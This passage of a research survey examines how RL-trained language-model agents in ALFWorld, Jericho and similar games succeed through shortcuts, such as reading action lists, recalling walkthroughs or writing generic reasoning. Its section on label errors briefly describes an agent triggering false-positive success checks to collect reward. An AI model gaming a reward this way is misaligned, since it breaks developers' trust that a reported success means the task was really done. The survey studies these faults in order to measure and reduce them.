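where A is the action whose correctness the edit changes and π is the probability that the agent chooses it. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. Suppose an agent takes the bowl in seven of eight samples from the original prompt, and in one of eight after the edit removes the bowl. Then R = −(1/8 − 7/8) = 0.75. A score of 1 means that the agent always follows the edit.

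In the table below, the first three columns of numbers are averages over the four kinds of edit. The last column covers only the false "Nothing happens" edit, with the action list changed to match.

| Agent | Description edited | List edited | Both edited | False report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| The same after GiGPO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
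| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| The same after GRPO | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| The same after GiGPO | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

These figures partly support the use of success labels as rewards. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the larger model's responsiveness to what is in the room, although observation was not rewarded directly. An agent can't finish a task without noticing the target, so rewarding success also encourages noticing it. But the reward is the same whether the agent learns that the target is present from the observation or from the action list, and the small GiGPO agent mostly uses the list.

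Training hardly changed how the larger model reacts to a report of failure. In ordinary ALFWorld games, a valid command always works, so the agent had little reason to learn to check. The test with a 30% failure rate showed that even when commands fail silently, ignoring the report adds a few steps but rarely makes the agent lose the game.

Success rates can also rank agents differently from these tests. Among the small models, the GiGPO agent solves 79.1% of the unfamiliar games and the GRPO agent 60.5%, but the GRPO agent responds more to the description and much more to reports of failure. This comparison uses one trained model for each method, so it is weak evidence about GRPO and GiGPO in general.

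The other part of LOOKOUT runs complete games under altered conditions. Chen and Chen empty every observation, add decoys to the action list, do both at once, or add a hint to the task that names the receptacle where the target supposedly is.

| Condition, unfamiliar rooms | GiGPO, 7B | GiGPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.8% | 79.1% | 60.5% |
| Observations emptied | 74.6% | 52.2% | 18.7% |
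| Decoys in the list | 83.6% | 61.2% | 49.3% |
| Both | 23.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Commands fail silently | 87.3% | 67.2% | 52.2% |
| True hint | 99.3% | 91.8% | 77.6% |
| False hint | 64.9% | 61.9% | 38.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter agent solves 100 of the 134 games without seeing any descriptions, compared with 123 normally. The drop is smaller when only the action list is unreliable. With no descriptions and an unreliable list, the agent solves 32 games, not many more than the 25 that the list-reading script solves when the list contains decoys. The agent evidently uses both the descriptions and the list, and can usually succeed with only one of them.

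The false hint lowers the same agent's success rate by 26.9 percentage points. In every game the agent goes to the named receptacle first, but a wasted visit takes only a step or two out of 50, so most of the drop must come from what happens afterwards. One plausible explanation is the agent's short memory. Its prompt repeats the task, including the hint, at every step but contains only the last two steps, so the agent may soon have no record of having checked the receptacle.

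### What the tests leave open

Chen and Chen ran each of the six agents once per game, always choosing the most probable output. With 134 games, the sampling error is roughly 5 to 8 points in either direction, so small differences between conditions could be due to chance, but the drops to 74.6% and 23.9% are too large for that. Agents trained without the action list, or by imitating expert trajectories, may use their input differently.

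A more serious objection is that the agents never met decoys or silent failures in training, so they may do badly because the situation is unfamiliar rather than because they observe poorly. Chen and Chen propose to settle this by training a control agent on altered games.

This objection applies only to the agents' failures. The strongest agent solved three quarters of the games with blank observations, which are as unfamiliar as decoys. If unfamiliarity hurt it at all, the action list alone could support an even higher success rate. The evidence that agents can do without the description is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cannot cope with a misleading list.

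Patrol's perfect score shows that an agent can complete ALFWorld games with only a search order, a template for each type of task and one fact per stop, so a high success rate cannot prove that an agent does anything more sophisticated. The score is not evidence that trained agents work like Patrol, and at least one of them, GiGPO-7B, handles failed actions differently. When 30% of manipulations fail silently, Patrol's success rate falls to 33.6% because it continues with its template regardless, while GiGPO-7B eventually detects that something is wrong and solves 87.3% of games. Adding one rule to Patrol, to repeat any command that returns "Nothing happens", brings it back to 100%.

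The script matters to a developer who trains on the success label, even if no current agent resembles it, because a simple routine that succeeds as often as careful observation earns just as much reward.

### Whether using the list is legitimate

Relying on the action list isn't necessarily wrong, because many software systems provide one, such as a menu in which only the currently valid options are active. If an agent will always have such a menu in deployment, there is no reason to penalise the agent for using it. Chen and Chen warn that people could use their tests to dismiss agents whose use of the list is harmless in deployment. Cui and colleagues, who keep the list out of their benchmark, say they want such aids documented, not forbidden.

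The defence depends on what produces the list. ALFWorld's engine computes it from the true state of the room, as a booking system could compute its own menu. A household robot would have to build its list from camera images, so it would need to recognise the bowl before "take bowl 1" could appear. An agent trained with ALFWorld's list doesn't need to recognise objects, so its success rate with the list is weak evidence of how well the robot would do.

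A list built from cameras would also contain mistakes, and the decoy test roughly indicates how much they would lower success rates. Decoys lower the success rate of the larger GiGPO agent by 8 points and that of the smaller one by 18. Real errors would persist, but they would be rarer than the decoys, which put a false entry at every receptacle.

When an agent will have an accurate action list in deployment, its success rate fairly predicts how often it will finish its tasks. The rate is still poor evidence that the agent reads descriptions or would notice if one contradicted the list. Chen and Chen recommend that benchmarks report a scripted reference and a score under altered conditions next to every success rate. They also suggest designing prompts that don't repeat information. Strong models don't need the list, since the leading ones in Cui and colleagues' tests solved every ALFWorld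 game without it.

### Text adventures without readable text

Researchers had similar doubts about text games before language models played them. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested an agent called DRRN on 12 Jericho games. Like many agents of its time, DRRN picked from a list of valid commands. It is a small neural network that encodes the observation and each command, estimates the future score for each command, and tends to choose the one with the highest estimate. Yao and colleagues point out that the list leaks information, because if "unlock box" is valid, there must be a locked box.

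They then removed the meaning of the text by using a hash function to turn every observation and command into a fixed random vector, so that even two sentences that differed by one word got unrelated vectors. The agent could still recognize the exact text it had seen before, but it could learn nothing from the words. In another version, the agent could read its commands, but its only observation was the name of its location.

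| What the agent received | Average share of points, 12 games | *Zork I* (350 points) | *Pentari* (70 points) | *Detective* (360 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 21% | 39.4 | 26.5 | 290 |
| Hashes | 25% | 35.5 | 51.9 | 290 |
| Location name only | 12% | 29.0 | 21.7 | 86.3 |

The agent given hashes did slightly better on average than the one given readable text. Both trained for 100,000 steps on a game and were then scored on the same game, so they only needed to memorise which command had earned points in which situation. When Yao and colleagues varied the random events between episodes, both agents averaged about 17%.

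This shortcut differs from the one in ALFWorld. The agent with hashes needs its observations to tell which situation it is in, but doesn't need to understand them. It does much worse with only a location name. An ALFWorld agent with blank observations can read the words in its commands but has no description, and it plays in rooms it has never seen, so random vectors memorised in one game would be useless there.

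A small transfer test supports this distinction. Yao and colleagues kept the text encoders trained on *Zork I* and retrained the rest of the agent on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. The agent with hashes scored about 0.3 out of 7 points, no better than starting from scratch. An agent that was also trained to predict which command led from one observation to the next scored about 1. The ordinary DRRN agent scored lower than the agent with hashes, so access to readable text alone had not taught it anything that transferred.

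Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) replied in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* that the need for language depends on the difficulty. One difficulty is that the current observation doesn't reveal everything, such as where the player last saw the lantern. In addition to readable text, they gave the agent a hash of nearby rooms and of the latest description of every room it had visited. The agent earned an average of 36% of the points across six games, compared with 30% for the best earlier version of DRRN that read the text. It therefore didn't need to understand the extra information to benefit from it.

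The other difficulty is the huge number of possible situations and commands. When Gu and colleagues removed the text encoders and left only hashes, the average fell from 36% to 21%, and the score on *Zork I* fell from 51.2 to 4.1. Giving the agent a perfect identifier for each state of the game hardly helped. An agent that sees only identifiers treats a house with its window open and the same house with its window shut as unrelated, so it has to learn everything twice. The 2021 hashes worked better because the agent received separate ones for the observation, the inventory and the location, so two situations with the same inventory still shared a hash.

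Removing the text encoders lowered scores more on some games than on others. On *Detective*, an easy game, the score fell only from 288.8 to 281.3. A high score on such a game is therefore no evidence that an agent understands what it reads, although a high score on *Zork I* after the same amount of training is at least some evidence of understanding.

### Remembered walkthroughs

DRRN had to memorise a game by playing it, but a language model may already have read the solution, because fans have published walkthroughs of the famous games for decades. The evidence on whether models use these walkthroughs has changed quickly.

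*Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (Tsai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT could describe *Zork I* but not recite its solution. When asked for a walkthrough, it invented one in which the mailbox contains a brass lantern. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini on routes between places in 11 Jericho games without showing it any gameplay. The model gave the right route in 10.9% of cases for *Zork I* and in less than 20% for every game. The paper attributes the correct answers to chance and generic knowledge. But it accepted only exact sequences of directions, so a model that had memorized the puzzles but not the map would also have failed.

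*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave models the official hint booklets for 25 Infocom games, and GPT-5's average progress rose from 37.8% to 70.0%. The booklets could hardly have added so much if GPT-5 had already been able to recall and use the solutions. A weaker model, GPT-OSS 120B, improved only from 12.0% to 18.1%, so hints help little when a model can't carry them out.

In February 2026, Gerrits reported in *Playing With AI* that leading chatbots still earned less than 10% of the points in *Zork I* on average. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 out of 350. When it entered the maze, it wrote that the maze "has a specific solution", but then planned to drop objects to mark its path or to work through the directions systematically. Gerrits notes that a systematic search would be pointless for a player who already knew the solution. The model may have memorized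 that a solution exists but not the solution itself.

By late 2026, recall had become a substantial part of play. Cui and colleagues quote GPT-6 Astra's remark about knowing the classic walkthrough. They write that earlier models also started on remembered sequences but got stuck in loops once their character died or something unexpected happened. GPT-6 Astra can recover and complete the remembered plan. A remembered plan earns points only if the agent can carry it out, so better agents can make this confound worse. But these points don't come from recall alone, because recovering from a surprise takes some reasoning about the current state of the game.

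Even GPT-6 Astra does not simply replay solutions. It earned 66.9% of the Jericho points in 500 steps, compared with 95.8% for the walkthroughs, and in 29 of the 54 games none of its five runs reached the maximum score. Nobody has measured how much of its score depends on memory. Cui and colleagues recommend using newly written games that no model can have read about.

The LessWrong post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes one informal test of this kind, using a private game that earlier agents had failed. When Claude Opus 5 solved it, the game's creator checked that no hints or solutions had leaked between parts of the system, then went through the log. The model had struggled with a puzzle involving a magnifying glass, revised its ideas and found the answer. The creator would have been more suspicious if it had solved the puzzle immediately. One game is very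 little evidence about how often this happens, but a memorised walkthrough is an unlikely explanation for that success.

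## Reasoning that no longer depends on the task or the observation

If an agent can finish a game while noticing little, a success label does not reward it for writing about what it notices. Over many updates, its reasoning can drift towards fluent sentences that would fit almost any room and task ("I should check the places I have not searched yet, then complete the goal"), while its success rate stays the same or even rises. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this template collapse. Other researchers had already reported a similar "thought collapse" in agents that play from images.

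### Varied sentences that fit any task

Developers often track the entropy of an agent's reasoning during training. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, so it drops to zero if the agent writes the same sentence every time. But developers usually measure it for one prompt at a time, and it can stay high if the agent writes many different sentences that have nothing to do with the prompt.

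Wang and colleagues separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is the prompt, meaning everything in the agent's context before a turn, and Z is the reasoning it writes in that turn. H(Z) is the total variety of its reasoning across all prompts. H(Z|X), which entropy monitors track, is the variety that remains when the prompt is fixed. The mutual information, I(X;Z), is the difference between H(Z) and H(Z|X), and it measures how much a reader could learn about the prompt from the reasoning alone.

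Suppose half of the tasks are about a bowl and half are about an apple. One agent has two sentences about bowls and two about apples, and picks at random between the two that match the task. Another has four generic sentences and picks at random among them, whatever the task.

| Agent | Total variety | Variety within one task | Dependence on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fit the task | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
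| All-purpose sentences | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The second agent would score as more varied than the first on an entropy monitor, although its reasoning is unrelated to the task.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test. They take a batch of prompts and the reasoning that the agent wrote for each, then use the agent being trained to calculate how probable each piece of reasoning is after each prompt in the batch. The score is the share of pieces that are most probable after the prompt they were written for. If the reasoning fits every prompt equally well, the score falls to chance, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts and 12.5% for eight. The test needs no second model.

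In the training runs that Wang and colleagues plot, this score dropped well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, a related estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The 0.39 correlation is modest, so many runs must have combined a good success rate with generic reasoning, or a poor success rate with reasoning specific to the input.

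### A group in which every attempt succeeds

Suppose an agent attempts the bowl task eight times under GRPO and succeeds every time. In three attempts its reasoning follows what it sees, and in the other five it writes generic sentences that would fit any task. All eight rewards equal the group's mean, so every advantage is zero, and the group does not favor the attentive reasoning over the generic sentences. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that with a binary label, only groups containing both successes and failures can have nonzero advantages.

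Uniform groups are common. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model eight times on each of 100 ALFWorld tasks. All eight attempts succeeded on 14 tasks, all eight failed on 25, and the results were mixed on the other 61. The 39 uniform groups contribute nothing to the update but still count in the batch average, so the average update is only 61% as strong as it would be without them.

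The problem grows as an agent improves. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts at every task, 43% of its groups of eight attempts will contain only successes. If it succeeds in 97%, 78% of the groups will.

An update can still change the model when the advantages are zero. The penalty for drifting from a reference model (the KL penalty) remains, and some methods add an entropy bonus for varied output. These regularisation terms apply to every attempt, whatever its reward. Wang and colleagues show that the size of the push from the task reward, g, has an upper limit:

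|g| ≤ C · √Var(R|X)

Here Var(R|X) is the variance of the rewards for one prompt, and C depends on how strongly the model's parameters affect its output. For a binary label and a success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and zero at 100%. When the researchers sorted prompts by reward variance, the task reward's contribution to the update grew with the variance, while regularisation's contribution stayed about the same. Regularisation therefore dominates the update when the variance is low.

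This limit applies to advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to rare results, including rare failures caused by bad luck.

The theory explains why nothing protects input-dependent reasoning in uniform groups, but it is less convincing about what destroys it. An entropy bonus could, because it directly encourages variety within each prompt but not differences between prompts. A KL penalty should instead help preserve input-dependent reasoning if the reference model's reasoning depends on the input. *RAGEN-2* proves that a model close to its reference has similar mutual information. It also reports that mutual-information estimates stayed stable in runs with KL or entropy regularisation but fell in the unfiltered baseline. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 maths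 problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The KL term dominated those updates too, but the paper concludes that it mainly kept the model from changing.

### Training only on tasks with mixed results

RAGEN had already trained agents only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. *RAGEN-2* lets the number of tasks vary from batch to batch. It ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the batch's total variance, such as 90%. If eight tasks had 8, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 successes in eight attempts each, the filter would keep the five with mixed results and drop the three whose attempts all succeeded or all failed.

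The table shows each run's best success rate without and with the filter. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to estimate future reward. MetaMathQA is a set of maths questions, and Countdown is a task where the agent must write a calculation that reaches a target number.

| Model and method | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
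| 0.5B, PPO | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 9.8% | 23.0% → 22.3% |
| 3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| 3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| 7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |

The filter's gains are large in Sokoban and uneven elsewhere. Their exact size is uncertain, because what appears to be the same Sokoban set-up reaches 23.6% with the filter in one comparison and 38% in another. A more direct experiment supports the view that reward variance matters. Wang and colleagues ranked Sokoban tasks by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained a separate agent on each. The agents trained on the two high-variance quarters succeeded 21.1% and 19.5% of the time, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for those trained on the two low-variance quarters. Mutual information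 fell with each step from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

The filter stops helping when the variance comes from the game's own randomness. In Frozen Lake, its advantage disappeared once 80% or more of the transitions were random. The filter also lowered GRPO's success rate in a Frozen Lake setting where all tasks had similar variance and it was discarding useful data.

Better training results do not always come with reasoning that depends more on the input. Agents trained with two variants of the filter solved 45% and 44% of the Sokoban puzzles but scored 36% and 89%, respectively, on the retrieval test. A developer could not have detected this difference in reasoning from their success rates alone. The unfiltered agent scored 54% on the test, higher than the first filtered agent, but solved only 17% of the puzzles.

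The filter also cannot distinguish a sound success from a flawed one, because it measures only how much the rewards vary. It would give the top rank to the invented group of two sound successes, two lucky ones, two sound failures and two poor ones, because a success rate of one half gives the highest variance. Yet that group contains no information about which reasoning is better. The filter also prioritizes a task if a shortcut succeeds and careful attempts fail, but it drops a group in which all eight attempts were careful and successful.

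Zhai and Wang's method compares the commands of eight parallel attempts after ten steps and abandons the group if the commands are nearly identical, since the attempts in such a group usually all succeed or all fail. In ALFWorld, this made training 10.7% faster and raised success on 50 unseen tasks by 2.5 percentage points, a little more than one task. This method also does not examine why the attempts agree.

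Wang and colleagues showed that template collapse can happen in small games, maths and online shopping. They did not test ALFWorld or ScienceWorld, so their experiments don't show how common it is in household simulators. Other researchers have measured related problems there.

### Choosing the action without the reasoning

If an agent's reasoning is generic but its actions still suit the situation, it must be choosing them some other way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* by having agents act with and without reasoning. To prevent reasoning, they started the model's answer with the tag that introduces an action, so the model had to name a command immediately.

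They trained models to imitate reasoning and actions in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a test of software tool use. During training, the actions the models chose without reasoning first improved about as fast as those they chose after reasoning, and the two matched more often. Reasoning helped throughout, but its advantage did not grow. The same was true on unseen tasks, both in complete games and when GPT-5.4 compared the two actions at a single step. Training on written reasoning had thus mostly taught the models to pick the right action straight from the prompt.

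Liu and colleagues then replaced a model's reasoning with a passage from elsewhere that supported a different action. Later checkpoints more often kept the action they would have chosen without any reasoning. This shows that the text had less influence on the action, but ignoring a passage from another situation may have been sensible.

To weaken the direct route, Liu and colleagues trained on only the reasoning, without the action that followed it, in a random share of the examples. This improved performance on unfamiliar tasks in most combinations of model and environment.

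### Acting when the task says "xxxx"

An agent that picks its actions directly from the prompt might still rely on any part of it, such as the task, the latest observation or its own past moves. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the task matters. They took moments from the middle of real games and replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx", leaving the history, current observation and available commands unchanged. They told the model in the prompt that it could act or ask the user a question.

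| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The table shows how often each model acted without asking what the task was. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, from July 2026, usually acted without asking in ALFWorld, but in ScienceWorld it asked more often than not.

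In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when the history made the next step obvious, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. For example, when it had just picked up an object and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step was to open the safe.

Acting without a task can be reasonable when the action only gathers information or suits almost any goal. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often noticed that the task was missing and acted anyway. In WebShop, it acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 actions, and GPT-5.4, which labelled the responses, classified all 920 as dependent on those requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely acknowledged that anything was missing, but it also returned very little analysis, so this is weak evidence that it failed to notice.

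### How training weakens the role of the task

The "xxxx" test used models that were already trained, so it cannot show where the habit comes from. Liu and colleagues therefore followed seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, as they learned to imitate recorded game trajectories, the same kind of training as the imitation step in rejection sampling. Over 800 updates, the models' attention to the words of the task declined overall, and attention to the current observation increased.

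The researchers also tested behavior by replacing the task with one that made the recorded next action wrong and counting how often the model chose that action anyway. For example, the agent might be holding an object that it now had to clean before putting it down.

| Model, ALFWorld | Before training | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
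| Ministral-8B | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |

Part of this increase may come from learning the game, because an untrained model often writes a malformed or odd command, which can't match the recorded one. Comparing the last two columns reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The rise was smaller when Qwen3-8B trained on all three environments together, reaching 7.2% in ALFWorld after 2,400 updates, so more varied training may help.

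Restating the task before every action does not necessarily keep an agent on task. Liu and colleagues collected successful GPT-5.4 trajectories that did this and trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned to restate the task, but its attention to the original wording still declined and it still repeated unsuitable actions. In one case, it put a cellphone in a drawer right after correctly writing that the task was to put two cellphones in the safe.

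That response would probably do well in a retrieval test, because the restated task makes it easy to match to its prompt. Mutual information can therefore be high even if the agent doesn't use what it writes. The mistake may not show up in the success label either, because the agent could take the phone out again and still finish in time.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. After 200 updates of GRPO, Qwen3-4B chose the unsuitable recorded action in 12.6% of ALFWorld cases, up from 1.4%, and in 34.8% of WebShop cases, up from 10.0%.

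### A loss that compares two tasks

Imitation training only increases the probability of the recorded response, whether the model produces it by checking the task or by continuing a familiar sequence. Liu and colleagues add a term, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), that distinguishes between the two.

Negative log-likelihood is a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. For each training example, TPNLL calculates it twice for the same response, once with the original task (L_original) and once with a similar but different one (L_replaced). The ratio

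ρ = L_replaced / L_original

is high if the response becomes much less probable when the task changes. A frozen copy of the model from before training supplies a starting ratio for each example, and the added loss is

0.3 · max(0, log ρ_start − log ρ_now)

Suppose that before training the values are 1.0 for the original task and 1.5 for the replacement, a ratio of 1.5. Training makes the response much more probable under both tasks, lowering the values to 0.20 and 0.24 and the ratio to 1.2. The extra loss is then 0.3 × log(1.5/1.2), or about 0.07. If the second value had fallen only to 0.30, the ratio would still be 1.5 and there would be no extra loss. The extra loss therefore penalizes learning the response only when it makes the model less sensitive to the task.

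In the reinforcement learning version, the developer copies some of the failed responses into prompts with a different task and trains the model to avoid them there too. The table gives success rates, averaged over three runs, on kinds of tasks the agents never trained on.

| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 54.9% | 25.4% | 47.3% | 42.5% |
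| Qwen3-8B, imitation with TPNLL | 59.4% | 32.3% | 51.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.7% | 22.3% | 70.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with changed tasks | 59.4% | 26.7% | 74.5% | 53.5% |

With only three runs each, the smaller gains could be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction. TPNLL also raised the average for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 47.1% to 52.6%, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 36.8% to 40.1%. The benefit disappeared when Liu and colleagues drew the replacement tasks at random instead of choosing similar ones, so it is unlikely that just any extra loss term would have worked as well. A response about cooling an apple is already improbable if the new task is about a lamp, so the model learns little from the comparison.

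Success on unfamiliar tasks is the right measure of the benefit. ALFWorld's held-out task types were cooling an object and placing two objects, the same tasks that agents with fixed habits struggled with in *Gradient Coupling*.

### Losing track during a long attempt

*STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault called trajectory neglect, in which an agent loses track of both the goal and its own history partway through an attempt. In the paper's example, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with GiGPO has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It picks up a CD at about step 20, examines it, and then goes off to a bed. Later it types "look at cd 2", gets the reply "Nothing happens", and types the same command again.

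STAPO tries to find such steps by how unsure the agent is. Raw entropy is misleading here, because an agent choosing among 32 sensible commands will naturally be less certain than one with few options. Qi and colleagues therefore compare each step with other visits to the same state:

normalised entropy = (H − mean H in that state) / standard deviation in that state

Steps with unusually high or low values tended to be worse moves, and the goal and history had less influence on them. For these steps only, STAPO adds a reward that increases with the difference between the agent's output on the full prompt and its output on a prompt without the goal and history. An agent could earn this reward by writing nonsense whenever the goal is missing, so a penalty keeps its output on the stripped prompt close to that of a reference model.

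| Model | ALFWorld, GiGPO | ALFWorld, STAPO | WebShop, GiGPO | WebShop, STAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7% | 92.2% | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8% | 96.9% | 72.8% | 77.6% |

For the smaller model in ALFWorld, removing only the history from the stripped prompt gave 90.9% and removing only the goal gave 89.0%, so forgetting past moves seems to be the larger problem. The reward encourages the agent to depend on its goal and history, but the success label is still needed to check that the agent draws the right conclusion from them.

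In one measurement, Qi and colleagues calculated how much the model's output in ALFWorld changes when the goal and history are removed. The average difference was 0.40 for the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.77 after GiGPO and 0.92 after STAPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning on success had thus made the agent more dependent on this information, which complicates the view that such dependence declines with training.

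Both findings can be true. Qi and colleagues removed the goal and the history together, and an agent may come to rely more on its past moves and less on the wording of the task. Their measure is also sensitive to confidence. If a trained agent is nearly certain of its action, any change in its choice produces a large difference, which an untrained agent that is less certain can't show.

### How far attention weights count as evidence

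Attention weights determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when producing the next one. They are easy to record, and both papers on agents' use of the prompt rely on them in different ways. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* reports that while an agent writes an action, nearly 80% of its attention goes to the prompt and the rest to the reasoning. Much of this follows from length, because a prompt with a long history contains far more tokens than the reasoning. The paper also reports that more than half of the most-attended positions are in the prompt, but if the prompt holds most of the tokens, we would expect this even if the model didn't favor the prompt.

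*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* avoids the length problem by reporting attention per token on the same 500 texts at every stage of training. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, attention to the task fell in most of the model's attention units after training.

Even so, a model can pay less attention to the task without using it less. In earlier layers, the tokens after the task can take in information about it, which later layers can then get from those tokens. Attention weights also add up to one, so more attention to the observation leaves less for everything else. Liu and colleagues also ran the replacement test because they recognise that later tokens can carry information about the task.

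Tests that change the input are stronger evidence than attention results, because they show what happens to the action. But they can create inputs that the agent would hardly ever meet in a normal game, such as a history of someone collecting a cellphone for the drawer followed by a task about the safe. LOOKOUT's edited games had the same weakness. The attention and replacement results support each other, but if they had disagreed, the replacement test would have deserved more trust.

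### A fault or an efficient habit

In an ordinary game, ignoring the task for a few steps does little harm. The agent chose its earlier moves to complete the task, so it can infer much of what it needs to know from them. For example, an agent that has fetched an apple and carried it to the microwave can be nearly certain, without rereading the task, that it should heat the apple.

Liu and colleagues also ran complete games with damaged task descriptions to test when the habit lowers success rates. In ALFWorld, they shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol still succeeded in 94.0% of games when it could not ask for clarification, compared with 94.7% with the full task. The two keywords contain nearly all the information needed, so there was little to ask about. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.0% to 47.3%.

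In ScienceWorld, the damaged task descriptions left out information that the game could not supply, such as which box to use for which result. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% with the full descriptions to 35.3% with the damaged ones. Letting the model ask questions raised the rate only to 52.0%, because it asked nothing in 78.7% of the games. Even when it could ask, it lost 62 games with the damaged description that it had won with the full one, and it asked no questions in 59 of them.

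Generic reasoning can also be efficient. "Search the places I have not visited" is good advice in every ALFWorld game, and an agent that writes it each time may have learned something true about the environment. A low retrieval score indicates a problem only if the situation calls for more specific reasoning. Sokoban puzzles differ in ways that affect every push, so generic reasoning is unlikely to help solve them, though the agent may still find good moves without it.

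The success rate on familiar tasks doesn't distinguish an efficient habit from a fault, because both lead to the same label. The difference shows when two tasks start with the same actions and then require different ones, such as heating and cooling the same apple.

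## Errors in the label itself: goal checks, partial credit and model judges

In the cases so far, the label was correct, and the fault was in how the agent finished the task. A label can also be wrong about whether the task was finished. A false positive marks an unfinished task as a success, and a false negative marks a finished one as a failure. A flawed success is neither, because the bowl is clean and in the cabinet, however confused the agent was.

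### What each error does to training

In rejection sampling, a false negative discards a good example, while a false positive adds a failed attempt to the demonstrations the model learns to imitate. The harm depends on how often the agent really succeeds. If a check passes 5% of failed attempts and never rejects a real success, the share of failures among the demonstrations rises as the agent's true success rate falls.

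| True success rate | Share of kept attempts that actually failed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 2% | 71% |

A check that is right 95% of the time can therefore fill the training set with failures if the tasks are hard enough.

The two errors have more similar effects in GRPO. If the check passes a share f of the failed attempts and rejects a share m of the successful ones, a successful attempt earns an average reward of 1 − m and a failed one earns f. The gap between them is 1 − f − m, so an extra percentage point of either error weakens the signal by the same amount.

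The two errors cause harm at different stages of training, though. Early on, many groups contain only failures and should not change the model. When f is 5%, 34% of such groups of eight contain at least one false positive, and a lone false positive gets an advantage of +2.65. Late in training, when most groups contain only successes, a single wrongly rejected attempt gets an advantage of −2.65.

These figures assume the errors are random. If the agent can trigger a false positive at will, doing so earns the same reward as finishing the task and is usually easier. If a method that works consistently gets a false negative, the agent learns to avoid it.

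*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an older study in games with graphics, directly compared the effects of false positives and false negatives. The experiments used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on *Minecraft*; the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*; and a Minigrid task that involves long navigation and handling objects. A model that compares images with text gave agents a bonus for behavior that resembled a written instruction. With artificial reward models, false positives lowered the final score more. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents tended to collect the bonus for easy actions, such as moving in some direction, instead of attempting the ones that needed good timing.

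This ranking may not hold for success labels. The bonus in these games was added to the game's own reward, so an agent that missed a bonus was no worse off than one trained without bonuses. A success label is often the only reward, and GRPO penalises a wrongly rejected attempt.

### ALFWorld's goal check and its expert

Nobody seems to have documented a case where ALFWorld's own goal check gave the wrong label. This isn't surprising, since the engine checks stored facts rather than interpreting text.

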